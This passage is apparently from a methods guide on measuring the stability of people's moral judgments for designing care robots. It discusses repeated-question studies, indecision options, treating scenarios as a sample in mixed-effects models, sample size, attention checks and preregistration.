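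Part of this link may be circular. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated scenarios. If someone kept switching between two patients, the model would have tended to give those patients similar scores. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights only from scenarios that did not repeat, and still found that people's answers were less stable when the choice was close.

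The number of features to compare seems to matter less than how close the choice is. The patients in one easy scenario differed on all five features, yet people were 99% stable on it. The lower stability on close calls is inconvenient for robot designers, because those choices reveal the most about how people trade one value against another.

### Error, mood or reconsideration

A nurse who changes her answer may have misread the scenario, slept badly or thought of a better argument. Only the better argument is a good reason for a designer to prefer her new answer.

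Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people rate the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". On average, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. The ratings that crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, so most were more than small shifts around the midpoint. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found similar stability in answers to two general questionnaires about morality, so the problem is not limited to sacrificial dilemmas.

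Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people a third time to find out whether they had reconsidered, and analysed the answers of 241 people. Those who had crossed the midpoint between the first two sessions had 4.9 times the odds of crossing it between the second and third, compared with those who had not. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes did not generally last, but the odds ratio doesn't show what share of people crossed back. About 12% of all ratings crossed the midpoint between the second and third sessions, so a ratio of 4.9 implies, very roughly, that a third of those who had crossed once crossed back.

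If answers varied only at random, about half of the people who changed their answer once would change it again. For example, if someone approves of a sacrifice at random 80% of the time and their first two answers differ, the second is equally likely to be a yes or a no. Their third answer will differ from a no 80% of the time and from a yes 20% of the time, which averages to 50%. The scale's midpoint makes the comparison rough, but a rate of one third suggests a mixture of noise and changes that lasted at least a week.

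Only about 16% of people reported changing their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People often don't know why their judgments change, so these reports are weak evidence against reconsideration as the cause of the reversals.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not test the effect of mood or tiredness. A researcher could ask about both at the start of each session, and repeat some scenarios both within a session and a week later. If people change their answers as often within 20 minutes as over a week, changes in mood or new arguments are probably not the main cause.

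Keswani and colleagues found some evidence of gradual change. Their participants chose between kidney patients in three to five sessions, and the average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the scenario. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session, and the models for the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random error would not produce this pattern. Some people also came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A designer should prefer the early answers if people were tired and the later ones if they had worked out what mattered, but can't tell which happened from the choices alone.

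A similar comparison in the earlier kidney research makes people look more inconsistent with themselves than they are. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of possible choices in the second study, while models of different people agreed on 73%. But each single-session model learned from about 60 answers, while the models of different people used all their sessions. Single-session models agreed on only 89% of choices even when the answers came from a perfectly consistent artificial rule, so much of the apparent inconsistency comes from having too little data for each model.

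### Letting people say they are torn

Some people may change their answer because neither option seems clearly right to them, and a forced choice hides this. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that, when given the option, people often express indecision about which patient should get a kidney, while language models almost never do.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish *conflict*, in which a person has strong reasons on both sides, from *indifference*, in which they have no strong reason on either. They simulated people who had to choose anyway. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority and some favoured whoever resembled them. A program that treated these answers as ordinary noisy preferences estimated the simulated people's priorities with an error of 14 to 24% of the largest possible.

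The program's decisions were still good on average, losing only 0.5 to 2.6% of the value at stake, but in the worst cases they lost 17 to 39%. So a care robot trained on forced answers might handle most refusals well and a few very badly.

The program learned the simulated people's priorities faster in most settings when they could report indecision. One button for "I cannot decide" worked almost as well as separate buttons for conflict and indifference. Real people might also press it to save effort, which the simulation did not include. A researcher can discourage this by asking for a reason. The interviewers in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) had people explain their reasoning on three hard kidney comparisons, one of which used two features that the person had already called relevant. Asking for reasons in two sessions could show whether people who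 changed their answer also changed their reason.

### Scenarios are a sample too

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a kind of situation, such as refused medicine, not just about the scenarios they wrote. The scenarios are therefore a sample, like the participants, and a small sample can lead to wrong conclusions.

In *When I Choose for You* (Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025), each of the 20 participants sat next to a confederate and read 42 dilemmas. After each dilemma, the confederate's question "What should I do?" appeared on the screen, and the participant chose one of two answers for the confederate. In one dilemma, a dying patient asks whether they are getting better, and the options are to tell the truth or to lie.

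Wiedemann and colleagues generated 50 dilemmas and their answers with ChatGPT, tested them in an online questionnaire and kept 42. They sorted these into seven categories, including life and death, personal relationships, and truth versus compassion. The 42 are a sample of the dilemmas ChatGPT writes on request, which may differ from those that nurses or robots face.

The study produced about 840 answers, but answers from the same person or about the same dilemma tend to resemble each other. A *mixed-effects model* takes this into account. In this study it has the form

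log-odds of the deontological choice = category average + person's offset + dilemma's offset

The category averages are *fixed effects*, the differences the researcher wants to estimate. The offsets are *random effects*. The model treats them as draws from a wider population of people and dilemmas, and estimates how much they vary.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
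| Dilemmas | 1.943 | 35% |
| People | 0.285 | 5% |
| Everything else | 3.29 | 60% |
| Total | 5.518 | 100% |

The 3.29 is π²/3, the variance this kind of model assumes, rather than measures, for the random noise behind each yes-or-no answer. This noise includes both a person's particular reaction to a particular dilemma and any wavering from day to day. Wiedemann and colleagues showed each dilemma once, so their data cannot separate the two, but repeating questions, as the kidney studies did, could.

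The other two variances are easier to understand as percentages. If an average person has a 50% chance of making the deontological choice in an average dilemma, the same person has an 80% chance in a dilemma one standard deviation above average. A person one standard deviation above average has only a 63% chance in the average dilemma. In this study, the choice depended much more on the dilemma than on the person.

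For planning a study, the next table shows the range in which the study's estimate would fall 95% of the time. The calculation uses the variances above and assumes that people split 50-50 on a typical dilemma of a given kind.

| People | Dilemmas | Answers collected | Likely range of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 5 to 95% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 6 to 94% |
| 20 | 6 | 120 | 23 to 77% |
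| 200 | 6 | 1,200 | 25 to 75% |
| 20 | 24 | 480 | 35 to 65% |

Adding 1,980 people to a study with one dilemma hardly helps, because they all read the same, possibly unusual, story. The ranges are uncertain because the variances come from only 20 people and 42 dilemmas. Scenarios about refused tablets would probably vary less than a set that ranges from crime to new technology.

The main finding of Wiedemann and colleagues is fragile because it rests on few dilemmas. People made more deontological choices in dilemmas about personal relationships than in those about truth and compassion (*p* = 0.037). The odds were about 16 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 227 times. The 42 dilemmas were divided into seven categories, an average of six each, and a different six about personal relationships might have shown no difference. The result also would not be statistically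 significant after a strict correction for comparing six categories with the seventh.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by changing one feature within each scenario. If the same 24 stories appear with and without the request for secrecy, it no longer matters that some stories produce more deontological choices than others. How much the effect of the request varies between stories still matters, so researchers need several.

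### How many people

The number of people matters more when a study tries to classify individuals. *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents* (Seakgwa, 2024) tested three programs that try to identify a user's preferred moral theory and found all three similarly inaccurate. But with the evaluation's 20 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so a moderately accurate program could easily have failed this test.

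Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong based their sample size on the precision they wanted. They calculated that they needed 282 people to estimate a reversal rate of 20% with a confidence interval no wider than 10 percentage points. They expected to lose some participants, so they recruited 461 and ended up with 288.

### What the remedies cost

**Random order** takes almost no effort to add. Someone who has just read about a missed heart drug may find a missed vitamin trivial, and shuffling the scenarios spreads such effects evenly. But the totals can still hide how many people an irrelevant change affects. If two groups read differently worded versions and their answers differ by 10 percentage points, the wording may have swayed 10% of people, or 40% one way and 30% the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers therefore also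 need to show both versions to the same people. This takes more of each participant's time, and some will notice the change and try to be consistent.

A researcher studying stability must also decide whether to change the order of the scenarios or the positions of the options between sessions. In the sacrificial dilemmas, each person saw the scenarios in the same order both times, so a new order could not have caused a reversal. The kidney studies swapped the patients' positions, so an undecided person who always picked the patient on the left would have looked unstable, as would a language model with a position effect.

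Researchers use **attention checks** to exclude people who do not read the questions. One check in the kidney studies described a patient whose life a transplant would shorten. Many people can be excluded this way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded 67 of 461 people in the first session and 68 of the 356 who returned for the second. Strict checks may also exclude people with poor eyesight or a failing memory, whose views matter a great deal in a study of care robots. Reading the scenario aloud to them and asking them to retell it would take longer but exclude fewer of them.

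Studies with **repeated questions** also lose participants. Only 29 of the 82 people in the second kidney study gave all 600 answers, and only 132 of the 1,410 in the larger study by Keswani and colleagues completed all five sessions. Those who stay are probably more conscientious than those who leave, so the results may underestimate how often people change their answers. People may also remember an earlier answer and repeat it, which is why Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between sessions. The larger kidney study paid participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 22 minutes, or roughly $22 for all five.

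A study that measures change usually has to ask people the same questions twice. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes using 20 dilemmas to measure how a conversation with a chatbot changed people's moral leanings. Some answers would change without any conversation, so such a study needs either a comparison group that answers twice without talking to a chatbot or two groups whose chatbots argue for opposite views.

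**Preregistration** means publishing a dated plan of the sample size, exclusions and main tests before collecting data. Seven categories of dilemma make 21 pairs, and a researcher who compares them all will probably find a statistically significant difference by chance. Naming one comparison in advance prevents this. Preregistration also makes a finding of no difference more credible. In *Justification optional*, a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people, participants accepted a chatbot's moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons. The plan takes time to write, and the researcher has to label any analysis added later as exploratory, as Boerstler and colleagues did with their analysis of response times.

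To study the refused tablet, a researcher could write 24 stories that vary the resident, the drug and the reason for refusing, each in two versions, with and without a request for secrecy. Each participant would read every story once, half of them in the version with the request, and could answer "I cannot decide". The researcher would repeat three of the stories in two later sessions, hidden among new ones. If people dropped out at the rate Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong saw over three sessions, the researcher would have to recruit about 380 people to finish with 200. With less money, dropping the later sessions would be better than cutting the stories from 24 to two, as long as the aim is to learn how the request affects answers in general rather than what each person thinks.
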